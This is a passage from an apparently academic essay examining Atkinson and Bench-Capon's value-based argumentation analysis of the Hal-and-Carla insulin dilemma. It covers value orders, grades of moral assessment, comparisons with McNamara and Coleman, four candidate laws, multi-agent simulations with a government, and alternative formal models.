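| Sacrificial | L_C > F_C > L_H > F_H | do not take | do not take | take only if he pays | take only if he pays |

A self-interested person puts his own life above the other person's life and his own money above the other person's money, but puts anyone's life above anyone's money. A selfish person puts even his own money above the other person's life. Swapping the two people turns the self-interested order into the noble one and the selfish order into the sacrificial one, so a noble Carla would use the same ranking as a self-interested Hal, and a sacrificial Carla the same ranking as a selfish Hal.

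The 2006 version of the paper claimed that there were only five possible orders. The later version adds a footnote conceding that there are others, such as one that treats the two lives equally but prefers one person's freedom. Even without ties, the five leave some out. Four values can be ranked in 24 strict orders. Half of these put L_H above F_H, and half of those also put L_C above F_C, which leaves six. The paper names four of them, and the other two are:

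- L_H > L_C > F_C > F_H, which puts Hal's life first but Carla's money before his. Hal takes the insulin in all four states and pays whenever he can.
- L_C > L_H > F_H > F_C, which puts Carla's life first but Hal's money before hers. Hal leaves the insulin in q0, takes it in the other three states, and pays only in q2.

The five orders that Atkinson and Bench-Capon name all rank the two people consistently, which excludes two orders that favour one person on life and the other on money. But one of the excluded orders, which puts Hal's life and Carla's money first, is a view that a decent person might hold. A man may insist on saving his own life and still think that he, rather than the woman whose insulin he took, should bear the expense.

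The paper's own summary is also too simple. According to that summary, Hal should take the insulin and not pay if his interests rank above Carla's, but if hers rank above his, he should take it only if he pays. The first claim is true of the selfish order but not of a self-interested Hal, who pays in q2. The second is true of the sacrificial order but not of a noble Hal, who takes the insulin in q1, where he cannot pay.

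### Treating the two people equally

Atkinson and Bench-Capon take the moral verdict to be the one given by the order that treats Hal and Carla alike. They reason that someone considering the problem in the abstract does not know which of the two will lose the insulin, and so has no reason to favour either. A neutral observer "in full possession of the facts" would reach the same judgement.

Such an observer concludes that Hal should take the insulin in q1, q2 and q3, because both people will then live if someone replaces it. He should not take it in q0, because one of them will die whatever he does. Hal must pay in q2 and may choose whether to pay in q3. In q0 and q1 he has nothing to pay with.

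Legal authority supports telling Hal to leave the insulin in q0. Lyons (2013) describes the traditional rule that nobody may take an innocent life, even when some innocent person is bound to die and human choice determines who. The best-known authority is *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, in which shipwrecked sailors had killed a cabin boy for food. Lord Coleridge said in that case that to sacrifice one's life "may be the plainest and highest duty". Lyons adds that some modern theorists reject the rule, as does the American Model Penal Code in certain circumstances. But Christie, who discusses the Code's defence in connection with killing one person to save several, writes that nobody believes in a general privilege to kill an innocent person to save one's own life. If Hal took the insulin in q0, one person would die and only one would be saved.

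The precedent is inexact because Hal takes insulin that Carla will need later, whereas the sailors killed the boy directly. The model does not represent this difference. It records the same minus for L_C whether Carla dies because Hal took her insulin or because he stabbed her.

In q3 the neutral observer cannot decide who should bear the cost, because either Hal or Carla will end up without money and the observer has no reason to prefer one to the other. In a simulation by Chorley and colleagues, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon summarise, Carla waited in this state for Hal to compensate her, but he was not prepared to. Neither acted until her health became critical, when she bought insulin herself. Hal paid only if the programmers had made him noble or sacrificial.

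### When Hal doesn't know what Carla can afford

Hal cannot tell whether Carla has money, so he may be in q0 or q1 if he has none himself, and in q2 or q3 if he has some. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore strengthen the test for a justified action. Under a single value order, the argument for the action must appear in every preferred extension of every state Hal may be in.

Take first a Hal with money. Under equal treatment there are three extensions to consider:

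- q2: {A1, A3, A6, A7, A9, A11, A12}
- q3, if he pays: {A1, A3, A4, A7, A9, A11, A12}
- q3, if Carla buys: {A1, A4, A5, A7, A9, A11, A12}

A1 is in all three, so Hal should take the insulin. A3 is missing from the last one, so equal treatment alone does not settle whether he should pay. Neither does the self-interested order, which requires payment in q2 and rejects it in q3. The noble and sacrificial orders support payment in both states. Only the selfish order rejects payment in both, and to use it Hal would have to rank his own money above Carla's life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that he must take the insulin and pay, even if it turns out that Carla could have afforded a replacement.

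They also give a version of this argument that does not depend on the list of orders. Hal justified taking the insulin by saying that his life mattered more than Carla's freedom to spend her money. If he now keeps his own money when she may have none, he has to say that his freedom matters more than her life. Anyone who accepted his first reason ranks life above freedom, and so will reject this one.

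This is a good argument, and it would persuade many people who had never heard of value orders, but it makes payment a precaution. Hal pays because Carla may die if he doesn't, so his reason disappears once he learns that she can afford more insulin. He has some time to find out, because her need is not immediate, and he could leave a note or telephone her. If she has money, he is in q3 and equal treatment no longer requires him to pay, whereas on Coleman's account he would still owe her for what he took.

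The test also requires Hal to pay regardless of whether the chance that Carla is penniless is one in two or one in a thousand. This may be reasonable when paying costs only as much as some insulin and not paying could lead to a death, but the framework does not represent the chance or the size of the loss.

Suppose Hal has no money. Equal treatment and the noble order both accept A1 in q1 and reject it in q0, so neither justifies taking the insulin or leaving it. To take it in both states, Hal has to rank his life above Carla's, as in the self-interested order. To leave it in both, he has to rank her money above his life, as in the sacrificial order only. Either choice may therefore be wrong. If he takes the insulin in q0, Carla dies. If he leaves it in q1, he dies to save her the price of a replacement, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an unnecessary waste.

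They think it would be "impossibly demanding" to expect Hal to put Carla's lesser interest before his own greater one. Carla could only demand this by being selfish herself. So they call taking the insulin excusable even if the state turns out to be q0. In that case, however, it is not morally correct.

The excuse depends on Hal's ignorance. If he knew that Carla had no money, equal treatment would require him to leave the insulin and die. He therefore has a motive not to ask about her money, even if he could easily do so, because the answer might remove his excuse. The story avoids this problem by giving him no time to ask, but anyone using the model to judge other cases would need to add a duty to find out what one reasonably can.

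None of the five named orders gives Hal a policy that is both decisive and moderate. Equal treatment and the noble order leave a poor Hal undecided about taking the insulin, and equal treatment and self-interest leave a rich Hal undecided about paying. The selfish and sacrificial orders settle every case, but Hal lets Carla die to save his own money under the selfish order, and may let himself die to save Carla's under the sacrificial one. The unnamed order that puts Hal's life and Carla's money first avoids both extremes, because he always takes the insulin and pays if he can. He never needs to know what she can afford.

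### Grading what Hal does

Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn these results into a scale of moral assessment:

- An action is *obligatory* if the morally correct order justifies it.
- If the morally correct order justifies no action, an action is *permissible* if the self-interested, noble or sacrificial order justifies it.
- A permissible action is *excusable* if it follows from the self-interested order, *praiseworthy* if it follows from the noble order, and *supererogatory*, or beyond the normal requirements of morality, if it follows from the sacrificial order.
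- An action that only the selfish order justifies is *prudentially correct* but not morally permissible.

Here is how the scale applies when Hal doesn't know whether Carla has money.

| Hal's situation and choice | Named orders that justify it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No money: take the insulin | self-interested, selfish | excusable |
| No money: leave it | sacrificial | supererogatory |
| Money: take it | morally correct, among others | obligatory |
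| Money: pay | noble, sacrificial | praiseworthy or supererogatory |
| Money: do not pay | selfish | prudentially correct, not permissible |

"Excusable" has an unusual meaning in this scheme, where it describes a kind of permissible action rather than a kind of wrong. If Hal is poor and takes the insulin, his action is permissible, although it may turn out not to have been the morally correct one.

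Payment is harder to classify. Equal treatment does not justify it in every extension, so it is not obligatory under the definitions. Two other orders justify it, so the definitions apply two different terms of praise to it. Yet not paying, the only alternative, is impermissible, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that Hal must pay if he is to act morally. In the standard logic of obligation, an action is obligatory exactly when not doing it is impermissible. Hal would then have a duty to pay and deserve no special credit for doing so. A modeller could remove the conflict by adding that an action is also obligatory if every alternative is impermissible.

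The difficulty arises because the grades describe a person's attitude, namely the ranking that would lead him to an action, but whether he has done more than his duty depends on what else he was allowed to do.

### Doing more than duty requires

In *Doing Well Enough* (1996), the philosopher Paul McNamara argues that logicians had long confused optional actions with indifferent ones. An action is *optional* if it is neither required nor forbidden, and *indifferent* if it does not matter morally whether anyone does it. Running into a burning building to rescue a child is optional but matters morally, so a theory that sorts all actions into required, forbidden and indifferent cannot classify it.

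To make room for it, McNamara introduces the minimum that morality demands. Suppose that someone has promised to contact a friend and can either write or visit, but is too busy to do both. Visiting would be better. Either will keep the promise, so neither is obligatory, but a person who does only the minimum will write. In McNamara's notation, PE p means that p is permissible and MI p means that doing the minimum involves p. His definition of a supererogatory action is:

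SU p if and only if PE p and MI not-p

The action is allowed, and anyone who does only the minimum will not do it. Visiting the friend meets both conditions.

The definition relies on a ranking of all acceptable outcomes from worst to best. An action is obligatory if it occurs in every acceptable outcome. It is supererogatory if it occurs in some of them, but in none at or below a certain point in the ranking. It is indifferent if every level of the ranking includes outcomes with it and outcomes without it.

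A supererogatory action does not have to be the best one available. In another of McNamara's examples, two children are trapped in different parts of the building, and the minimum is to raise the alarm and wait to direct the firefighters. Someone who rescues one child has done more than the minimum, even if rescuing both would have been better. *Must We Be Perfect?* cites an argument by Benn that supererogatory actions are praiseworthy by nature but need not involve extreme sacrifice.

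Atkinson and Bench-Capon translate McNamara's account into their own terms. An agent must bring about some result and can do so by either of two actions. One does more for the good of everyone involved, and the other does more for the agent himself. An agent who follows the noble order chooses the first, and one who follows the self-interested order chooses the second. They conclude that what McNamara calls supererogatory is what they call praiseworthy.

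They use "supererogatory" only for unselfishness so extreme that the required result may not come about. If a penniless Hal leaves the insulin when Carla could have bought more, he dies needlessly, and they accept that the requirements of morality are then not met, even though Hal is the one who suffers and he chose to. They mention a saying among Church of England clergy, "God preserve us from saints". McNamara could not call Hal's action supererogatory, because his definition requires a supererogatory action to be permissible. The two accounts therefore use the word differently, and McNamara's sense is the better one for praising the rescuer at the fire.

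Their translation also doesn't fit one of their own cases. Suppose Hal knows that he is in q3. If he pays, Carla ends up with money and he doesn't. If he doesn't pay, he ends up with money and she doesn't. Atkinson and Bench-Capon take the common good to be the total of the individual goods, so the two outcomes rank equally. If McNamara's ranking used the same measure, paying would be indifferent. But a noble Hal pays and a self-interested Hal doesn't, so paying is praiseworthy on the Liverpool scale. To get the same result from McNamara's definition, one would have to rank the outcome in which Hal pays above the one in which he doesn't, for example because he took Carla's insulin, but the values in the model give no reason to do so.

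### Comparison with the earlier answers

The table compares these verdicts with the positions in the original dispute and with Bench-Capon's 2002 analysis. Christie appears twice because the Liverpool summary of his view differs from what he wrote in 2006.

| Source | May Hal take the insulin? | If he can pay, must he? | If he cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman | yes; Carla keeps her daily dose | yes | he was still justified if he is willing to pay later |
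| Christie, as the Liverpool authors summarise him | yes | no | he may still take it |
| Christie (2006) | doubtful; the law would probably treat it as theft | legally, yes | poverty does not make the taking lawful |
| Bench-Capon (2002), Carla diabetic | only if he replaces it before she needs it | yes | he may not take it |
| Thirteen arguments, equal treatment, facts known | yes in q1, q2 and q3; no in q0 | yes in q2; optional in q3 | he may take it only if Carla has money |
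| Thirteen arguments, Hal ignorant of Carla's means | yes with money; excusable without | yes | taking it is excusable |

The two Liverpool analyses agree when Carla has no money. In both, Hal should leave the insulin in q0, and take it and pay in q2. They differ only when Carla has money. In Bench-Capon's six arguments, the only answer to the danger to Carla's life was that Hal should replace the insulin. They left out the possibility that Carla might buy more herself. Atkinson and Bench-Capon had to consider that possibility once they had specified who has money, and it allows a poor Hal to take the insulin in q1 and makes payment optional in q3.

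The change of values also affects whether Hal should pay Carla. In 2002 the argument for payment rested on property, so Hal had a reason to pay her even if she could easily afford a replacement. That reason no longer applies in the later model, where payment can only protect her life or her money. When her life is safe, her money counts as much as Hal's, so treating them equally doesn't settle whether he should pay.

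This also explains the disagreement with Coleman about q3. For Coleman, Hal owes compensation because he took something that belonged to Carla. Under equal treatment, her ownership of the insulin doesn't affect who should bear the cost. When Hal doesn't know her means, the model gives the same answer as Coleman, that he must pay, but only because she may be in danger. If she told him that she had plenty of money and still wanted to be paid, Coleman would support her claim, but a neutral observer using the model would have no reason to.

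Coleman and the model also differ when Hal cannot pay. In q1, both allow him to take the insulin, but Coleman can add that Hal should pay if he ever has the money. The transition table ends with Carla's purchase, so it has no later stage at which Hal could settle the debt. In q0, the model does not allow Hal to take the insulin. This does not contradict Coleman's view, because Carla's life is never at risk in Coleman's story.

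The Liverpool authors attribute to Christie the position that Hal may take the insulin and need not pay even when he can. This position matches the selfish order in every state. It is much less attractive in their version of the case than in Coleman's. In q2, if Hal refuses to pay, he lets Carla die to keep his money. The premise that nobody should die because of poverty cannot support his refusal, since Carla is the poor one in q2.

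No ranking of life and freedom expresses Christie's objection to Hal's taking what belongs to someone else. An audience could reject A1 in q1 by ranking Carla's money above Hal's life, but Christie's objection is about who may decide what happens to her property. It would apply even if she could replace the insulin for free.

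## From one verdict to laws and state help

A legislature has to write one rule for everyone who might lose their insulin, regardless of their wealth or how they rank their own interests. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the transition table to compare four rules. They assume that a just law treats citizens equally, so the legislator may use only the value order that treats Hal and Carla alike. They also assume that the legislator wants the best outcome for the two together.

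In q0, where neither has money, one of them dies whatever happens, and the legislator has no preference about which. In q1 and q2, where only one of them has money, the best outcome is q14, in which both live and neither has any money left. In q3, where both have money, both can live and one can keep some money, and the legislator again has no preference about which.

### Four possible laws

The table shows what happens under each law from each of the four starting states, assuming that Hal takes the insulin if the law allows it and both people can then survive, and that Carla buys more if she has to.

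| Law for anyone in Hal's position | q0, neither has money | q1, only Carla has money | q2, only Hal has money | q3, both have money | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Must take the insulin | Carla dies (q12) | both live (q14) | both live if Hal pays (q14); if not, Carla dies (q15) | both live; either may bear the cost (q16 or q17) | Hal in q0 |
| 2. May take it only if he pays | Hal dies (q5) | Hal dies (q7) | both live (q14) | both live; Hal bears the cost (q16) | Carla, except in q2 |
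| 3. May take it, and must pay if able | Hal decides who dies (q5 or q12) | both live (q14) | both live (q14) | both live; Hal bears the cost (q16) | Carla in q3 |
| 4. Must take it, and must pay if able | Carla dies (q12) | both live (q14) | both live (q14) | both live; Hal bears the cost (q16) | Hal in q0, Carla in q3 |

Law 1 has no rule about payment, so a selfish Hal can obey it in q2, keep his money and let Carla die. Law 2 fails in q1, where Hal has to die because he is poor, although Carla could have bought a replacement. A penniless Hal raises the same objection to Coleman's idea of an "ex post contract".

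Laws 3 and 4 never miss the best outcome in the table, but both make Hal bear the cost in q3, where equal treatment gives no reason to prefer Carla. Law 4 also settles in advance that Carla dies in q0, while Law 3 leaves that choice to Hal. Law 3 succeeds in q1 only if Hal takes the insulin, which it permits but does not require, and a sacrificial Hal would leave it and die.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that none of the four is both even-handed and effective. A legislature that refuses to favour either person can only *permit* Hal to take the insulin and *permit* him to pay. This works if people follow the self-interested or the noble order, since either would lead Hal to pay in q2, but it fails if he is selfish. A legislature that does not trust people to pay voluntarily may accept favouring Carla in q3 in order to protect her in q2, and pass Law 3. A very controlling one might pass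 Law 4, which reaches a best outcome even if everyone acts purely in their own interests.

There is a good case for Law 3 on the authors' own principles. They defended equal treatment by pointing out that nobody knows before the accident who will lose the insulin. By the same reasoning, a law that always makes the taker pay favours a role but gives everyone the same prospects, because each person is as likely to receive the payment as to make it. Mere permission is also less neutral than it looks. A selfish or self-interested Hal will keep his money in q3, and in q0 he will take the insulin and let Carla die, so a legislature that expects most people to act this way knows whom its permission will benefit.

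In *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept a law that favours one party when two trains share a single-track tunnel. If both are waiting to enter and each cares most about safety, neither moves, because neither can be sure that the other will stay still. A law that makes the eastbound train wait favours the westbound one, but both gain, since without it they would be stuck. Law 3 gives Hal no such gain in q3 once the accident has happened. Without a law, Carla eventually buys her own insulin and he keeps his money. He can welcome Law 3 only by considering that he might equally have been Carla.

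A fifth law would meet both of the authors' requirements. Under this law, Hal may take the insulin, but must pay if he is able to and Carla cannot afford a replacement. He then has to pay in q2 and is free to choose in q3, and the other two starting states are as under Law 3. So the earlier paper showed only that none of the laws it considered was even-handed, although Chorley and Bench-Capon later described it as showing that no even-handed law could be formulated.

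The fifth law has practical drawbacks. When Hal takes the insulin, he does not know what Carla can afford. Bench-Capon advises legislators to frame rules so that people can tell whether they are complying, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*. But payment comes later, when Hal could ask her or a court could find out. A more serious problem is that the law rewards Carla for hiding her money.

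### A principle for Hal

Hal may also want a reusable rule for himself, the kind Hare thought should come out of hard cases. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reject a separate principle for each of the four starting states because Hal would never know which one to apply. They also reject a single principle for all four because it would ignore whether he has money, which he does know.

The resulting principle is that Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla if he has money, but may choose whether to take it if he has none. In q3 the principle favours Carla, but Hal is free to favour her even if the government should not make him. That freedom also lets him leave the insulin when he has no money, since he has no duty to save himself.

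If everyone followed this principle, a legislature would hardly need Law 3, since people would already pay when they could. But the principle gives a penniless Hal no guidance beyond permission.

### Two people choosing for themselves

The Liverpool group tested the reasoning in two computer simulations, both published in 2006. The first, by Chorley and colleagues, is a Java program that uses the repaired model with opening hours and three levels of health and money. It assumes that Hal and Carla each know how much money the other has.

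At each step, the program generates an argument for every value that an available transition promotes or demotes. Each person then sorts the arguments that concern his or her own actions. Arguments for promoting a value come first, starting with the value that the person ranks highest. Neutral arguments follow, and arguments about losses come last, with the loss of the most important value at the very end. The program takes the arguments in order and puts three questions to each:

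- Might the action lead to a state that this person wants to avoid?
- Might the other person fail to do their part?
- Will every later state be worse than the present one?

The program can dismiss a danger raised by the first question if the other person also has a reason to avoid it and no stronger reason to bring it about. The first argument to survive all three questions decides what the person does. If no argument for promoting a value survives, the person looks for the least damaging option and accepts the loss it brings.

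Chorley and colleagues print one run in full. Hal and Carla each have one unit of money, enough for one supply of insulin, and both are selfish. Hal takes Carla's insulin at once because it restores his health. In the next step, his only positive argument is for paying Carla, which would increase her money. That argument depends on her doing nothing in the meantime, but she has a reason to act because her health would otherwise become critical. Hal therefore does nothing, even though Carla may then have to spend her own money. Carla's argument for doing nothing and receiving Hal's payment also fails, because he has a reason to keep his money. She does nothing anyway, and buys insulin only after her health becomes critical.

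Carla waits because the program disregards the danger to her health once it finds that Hal also has a reason to avoid it. He has one because even a selfish person's ranking includes the other person's life. But he ranks his own money higher, so he will not spend it to protect her. The program checks only whether he would dislike the outcome, not what it would cost him to prevent it. If Carla had predicted his behaviour correctly, she would have bought insulin straight away and never been in danger. The delay therefore results from this rule for predicting other people, not from selfishness alone. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, later offered a method that makes no assumptions about other people's beliefs and preferences.

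Atkinson and Bench-Capon write that the first simulation confirmed their analysis. The simulation is a useful check on calculations that are easy to get wrong by hand. But it starts from the same actions and value orders as the analysis, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence that the verdicts are right, let alone that real people would behave this way.

The same caution applies to a conjecture in their paper. They suggest that the self-interested and noble orders will always lead to an outcome that is good for everyone taken together, and say that the simulations "empirically support" this. The verdicts already given confirm it for a Hal who knows the starting state, but a single story, however many times it is run, cannot establish it for other situations.

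A different kind of test would compare the approach with data on how people actually choose. Nobody has observed how a large group of people would act in Hal's position, but in *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply their approach to an economic experiment in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to share with another, who has no say. There they try to explain the choices of real subjects, including how those choices change when the task is presented differently.

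### A government that can act

A law only sets what Hal and Carla may do. In the second simulation, Chorley and Bench-Capon add a government that can change the outcome directly. Once the shops are open, the government can give insulin to someone who has none. It can also fine a person one unit of money for taking another's insulin without compensating the owner.

The government cares about its citizens' lives (L), their freedom (F), which again depends on money, and its own reserves (FS). Chorley and Bench-Capon assume that it respects its citizens' preference for life over freedom. Its reserves can then rank above both, between them or below both, so there are three possible value orders.

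A single value-based framework was not enough to evaluate the arguments, because different parties have to act on them. The government uses its own ranking of values to decide whether to supply insulin, and Carla uses hers to decide whether to buy it, so no single audience's ranking can settle both questions. The program lets each of the three parties choose separately and then combines their choices.

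Both citizens are selfish in the published runs, since that is when help is most needed. If the government has to favour one of them, it favours Carla as the "innocent" party, and so gives up the strict equality that Atkinson and Bench-Capon required of a legislator. It fines Hal if he can pay and does not, which in effect enforces Law 3.

Hal takes the insulin and does not pay in every run. The table shows what the government and Carla do next.

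| Government's value order | Neither has money | Only Hal has money | Only Carla has money | Both have money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L > FS > F | gives insulin | fines Hal, gives insulin | gives insulin | fines Hal, gives insulin |
| L > F > FS | gives insulin | gives insulin | gives insulin | gives insulin |
| FS > L > F | does nothing; Carla dies | fines Hal; Carla dies | does nothing; Carla buys | fines Hal; Carla buys |

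A government that puts lives first saves Carla in every case, even when neither citizen has money and no law could have saved both. If it ranks its reserves above its citizens' money, it also fines Hal whenever he can pay, which makes up for the cost of the insulin. If it ranks them the other way around, it bears the whole cost.

The worst result occurs when only Hal has money and the government puts its reserves first. The government takes exactly what a supply of insulin would cost from Hal, keeps it, and lets Carla die. Without a government, a selfish Hal would also have let her die, but a kinder Hal could have used the money to save her.

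### When help replaces responsibility

Carla never buys insulin if she expects the government to supply it. Under the order L > FS > F, the government would rather she used her own money. But she knows it will not let her die, so she can force it to pay by refusing to buy. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this with the history of prescriptions in Britain, which were at first free under the National Health Service. Over time, people came to find it odd that those who could afford to pay did not, and charges followed, broadly for those in work. They add that a simulation like theirs would have alerted a policy maker to the problem.

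A policy maker who had overlooked the incentive not to buy insulin would see it in the table. But Carla refuses to buy because the programmers made her selfish and told her what the government values. The run doesn't show how many patients would do the same or how much they would cost.

Chorley and Bench-Capon suggest a means test, under which the government supplies insulin only to people who cannot buy it. This suits a government that ranks its reserves above its citizens' money, but one with the opposite preference would rather pay for Carla's insulin than see her poorer. Carla has to know the policy, whatever it is. If she expects help from a government that puts its reserves first, she makes what Chorley and Bench-Capon call a fatal error. Discretion over whether to help is dangerous for the same reason, since a person who might not receive insulin would be foolhardy not to buy it if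 she could.

Help for Carla also removes Hal's main reason to pay her. Once the government protects her life, his payment could only protect her money, and anyone who ranks his own money above hers will not pay. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that only a noble or sacrificial Hal still compensates her. They worry that a well-intentioned government works against the development of a moral sense, because things turn out well without anyone having to be unselfish.

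The published table cannot show this change, because a selfish Hal would not have paid even without a government. The change occurs in the self-interested Hal in q2, who pays when there is no government because he ranks Carla's life above his money. He stops once a government exists, because her life is no longer at stake. It is debatable whether he has become worse, since his values are the same and he would still pay if she were in danger.

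### Fines and respect for the law

The ordinary fine costs Hal the same as compensating Carla, so it does not induce him to pay her, and in the simulation he waits for the fine. If he compared the final results, even a selfish Hal would have a slight reason to pay her, since he loses one unit either way and her interests count for something in his ranking.

One proposed remedy is a punitive fine larger than the compensation, so that Hal saves money by paying Carla. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that this works only if he has more than enough money. In the published runs, he starts with at most one unit, so a heavier fine couldn't take more from him than the ordinary one does.

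The other remedy is to give Hal a further value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe it as the social stigma of being fined, and Chorley and Bench-Capon as respect for the law, which Hal loses while he owes Carla for the insulin. Even a selfish Hal will pay if he ranks this value above his money. This follows directly from the ranking, so a simulation would add little. A government would need to know whether it can give people that much respect for the law, and how.

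Stigma and respect for the law would also have different effects in practice. A government that ranks its citizens' money above its own reserves never fines Hal, so he has no stigma to fear. Chorley and Bench-Capon think he is then probably right not to pay, because the government is in effect endorsing his choice. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in their paper on the trains that a sanction requires someone to discover the offence and impose the penalty, and that a person who may escape it has to weigh that chance against the gain. Carla was out when Hal entered her house, and if nobody can find out who took the insulin, neither a fine nor its stigma gives him much reason to pay, but respect for the law still does.

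## Where the verdict depends on the formal model

The verdicts on Hal come from one graph of thirteen arguments and one list of values, and someone who accepts the method could still build either differently. To find out how much this matters, each of the next three tests changes only one modelling choice and reruns the calculation, using the order that treats Hal and Carla alike. The tests apply the published rules to altered models and are not results from the Liverpool papers.

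### Letting A1 attack A2

In q0, where neither person has money, A2 (Hal should leave the insulin, or Carla will die) attacks A1 (Hal should take it, or he will die), and A1 attacks nothing. If the two lives rank equally, A2's attack succeeds and Hal must leave the insulin, which means he dies. Yet when Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss legislation, they use the same value order and treat Hal's death (q5) and Carla's (q12) as equally bad, so the legislator is indifferent about who dies.

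The critical questions support attacks in both directions between A1 and A2. CQ9 is the question of whether the recommended action demotes another value. A2 is the argument for leaving the insulin, which in q0 leads to Hal's death. A1 therefore amounts to a CQ9 objection to A2, based on Hal's life. This objection fits the formal condition better than A2's attack on A1 does, because Hal would die at the first step.

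If A1 also attacks A2, q0 has two preferred extensions under equal treatment:

- {A1, A6, A7, A8, A10, A11, A12}, in which Hal takes the insulin;
- {A2, A6, A7, A8, A10, A11, A12}, in which he leaves it.

Taking the insulin is now optional, which agrees with the legislator's indifference. The verdicts in the other three states stay the same, because another argument already defeats A2 there. The verdicts in q0 also stay the same for anyone who ranks one life above the other.

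The change matters most for a penniless Hal who doesn't know whether Carla has money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon called his taking the insulin excusable, since it would be wrong in q0. With the extra attack, taking and leaving it are both acceptable in q0, but taking it is required in q1. Atkinson and Bench-Capon used this pattern to conclude that a Hal with money should pay, because paying is required in q2 and acceptable in q3, and so sure to be acceptable. By the same reasoning, a penniless Hal should take the insulin.

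One could defend the original graph by saying that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one's own. Many people believe this, and the rule in *Dudley and Stephens* supports it. But no value or state in the model represents the difference, so only the direction of one arrow expresses the principle. A modeller who holds the principle should state it as an argument and then explain why a just law may ignore it.

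Later frameworks reduce the modeller's freedom here. Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, use modal logic, in which a formula can state what will be true after a sequence of actions, to check which plans reach a goal and which values each plan promotes or demotes on the way. An argument for a plan and an argument against the same plan then attack each other by definition, as do arguments for different plans. In their example, a robot has to fetch medicine, and its value system puts safety first, then keeping the robot in good condition, then privacy. It has three routes:

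- through a neighbour's garden, which demotes privacy;
- along the path and across the road away from the crossing, which promotes privacy but demotes safety;
- along the path, over the crossing and through some water, which promotes privacy and safety but may damage the robot.

Under the usual defeat rule, the safety argument for the third route defeats both the objection about the water and the argument for the second route, so the robot takes the third route and gets wet. The model has one agent whose actions have fixed results, so it would need a further extension to represent Carla's choice about buying insulin.

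Making the attacks mutual also addresses a common complaint about VAFs, that an audience can accept arguments that contradict each other. In the published graph, a self-interested Hal in q0 accepts both A1 and A2, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon need the concept of an effective argument to determine what he should do. If the attack is mutual, A1 defeats A2 and the contradiction disappears. But the accepted set then no longer contains A2, the unanswered reason against what he does, and someone who thinks Hal should act with regret may prefer to keep it.

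*Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) takes a different approach to missing attacks. It combines VAFs with a system by Esther Anna Corsi and Christian Fermüller that states each argument's claim as a formula of propositional logic and uses general principles to make implicit attacks explicit. If A1 claims that Hal takes the insulin and A2 claims that he doesn't, a principle that contradictory claims attack each other would supply the missing attack. But Jeromela could not apply the framework to his test case, a dilemma about self-driving cars, because he found propositional logic too weak to express it.

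*Taking the Long View*, the 2014 revision of the Liverpool scheme, closes the gap in the derivation of A2. In it, Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish an action that *ensures* a bad result, whatever anyone does next, from one that only *risks* it. Taking the insulin ensures Carla's death in q0 but only risks it in q2, where Hal can still pay. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that such differences could decide between arguments that share a value. In q0 each choice makes one death certain, so this would not settle the matter unless an immediate death counts for more than a later one, which would favour Hal.

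### Adding a record of the taking

Because q14 doesn't specify who paid for Carla's replacement insulin, payment can count in the model only as a way of preventing harm to her, not as compensation from Hal for what he took.

In *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) provide the structure needed to record what has happened. They attach a time to every state and joint action, and define a history as a chain of steps, each consisting of a state, the joint action performed in it and the state that follows. A modeller can then tell from Hal's history whether he has taken the insulin without paying for it, which Chorley and Bench-Capon recorded in a separate variable, Owes.

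The record alone changes no verdict. All the practical arguments in the graph appeal to life or freedom, and neither depends on what happened earlier. To make the record count, suppose that the modeller adds a value called redress, which Hal promotes by paying for what he took, and a new argument:

A14: Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla, to answer for having taken it. Value: redress.

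In q3, where both people have money, A14 conflicts with A5 (Carla buys the replacement) and A12 (Hal keeps his money). Carla can live whether or not Hal pays, so her life does not affect the comparison between A14 and A5, just as it did not affect the one between A3 and A5. If redress ranks below life but above freedom, A14 defeats both A5 and A12. A3 then has no rival, and Hal should pay according to the only preferred extension. If redress ranks below freedom, A12 defeats A14, and payment is optional again.

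With redress ranked above freedom, Hal must pay even if Carla tells him that she has plenty of money, so his payment is no longer merely a precaution. If he had no money at the time but earns some later, he still has a reason to pay, because his history still includes taking the insulin. The repair also removes the awkward result that not paying was impermissible but paying was not obligatory, since equal treatment now supports payment in every extension of q2 and q3.

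These are Coleman's conclusions, but they depend on adding his premise that even a justified taking calls for redress. A critic can use CQ16 to deny that redress is a legitimate value when nobody has done wrong. The larger model can represent this disagreement, which the original could not, but it gives neither side a new reason for its view.

Oren's *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* uses a different kind of record, in which each obligation has a target who must do something, a creditor to whom the target owes it, and a deadline. If the target fails to meet the obligation, the model records a violation, which can trigger a further obligation. A permission cancels the violation.

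Applied to Hal, this favours Coleman's critics. Suppose Hal has an obligation to Carla not to take her insulin, and violating it triggers a duty to pay. If necessity permits him to take it, the model records no violation and nothing triggers the duty, so Hal would owe Carla only if he had acted wrongly. Oren's logic can also make an obligation depend on any other fact, so a modeller who agrees with Coleman could let the taking itself trigger the duty, whether or not Hal had permission. The modeller therefore decides whether Hal owes Carla for a permitted taking by choosing the trigger, before calculating anything.

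### Adding property

The original valuation function cannot represent trespass because it compares only the states before and after an action. If Carla gave Hal her insulin, both states would be the same as if he broke in and took it. Any penalty for the theft would therefore apply equally to the gift.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson illustrate the general problem with a man waiting on a railway platform. He can read a novel, which he will enjoy, or a student's thesis, which is his duty, or he can go to the buffet and risk missing his train. Reading either one leads to the same possible states, in which he is still on the platform and the train has or has not arrived. The old model would need extra facts such as "chapter 1 read" to distinguish the two, although he enjoys the reading itself, not the fact of having read. They therefore let an action promote a value directly and add an argument scheme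 that mentions no resulting state: in circumstances R, do A, which promotes V. The 2014 revision has a separate function, ε, that labels a joint action with the values the action itself promotes or demotes.

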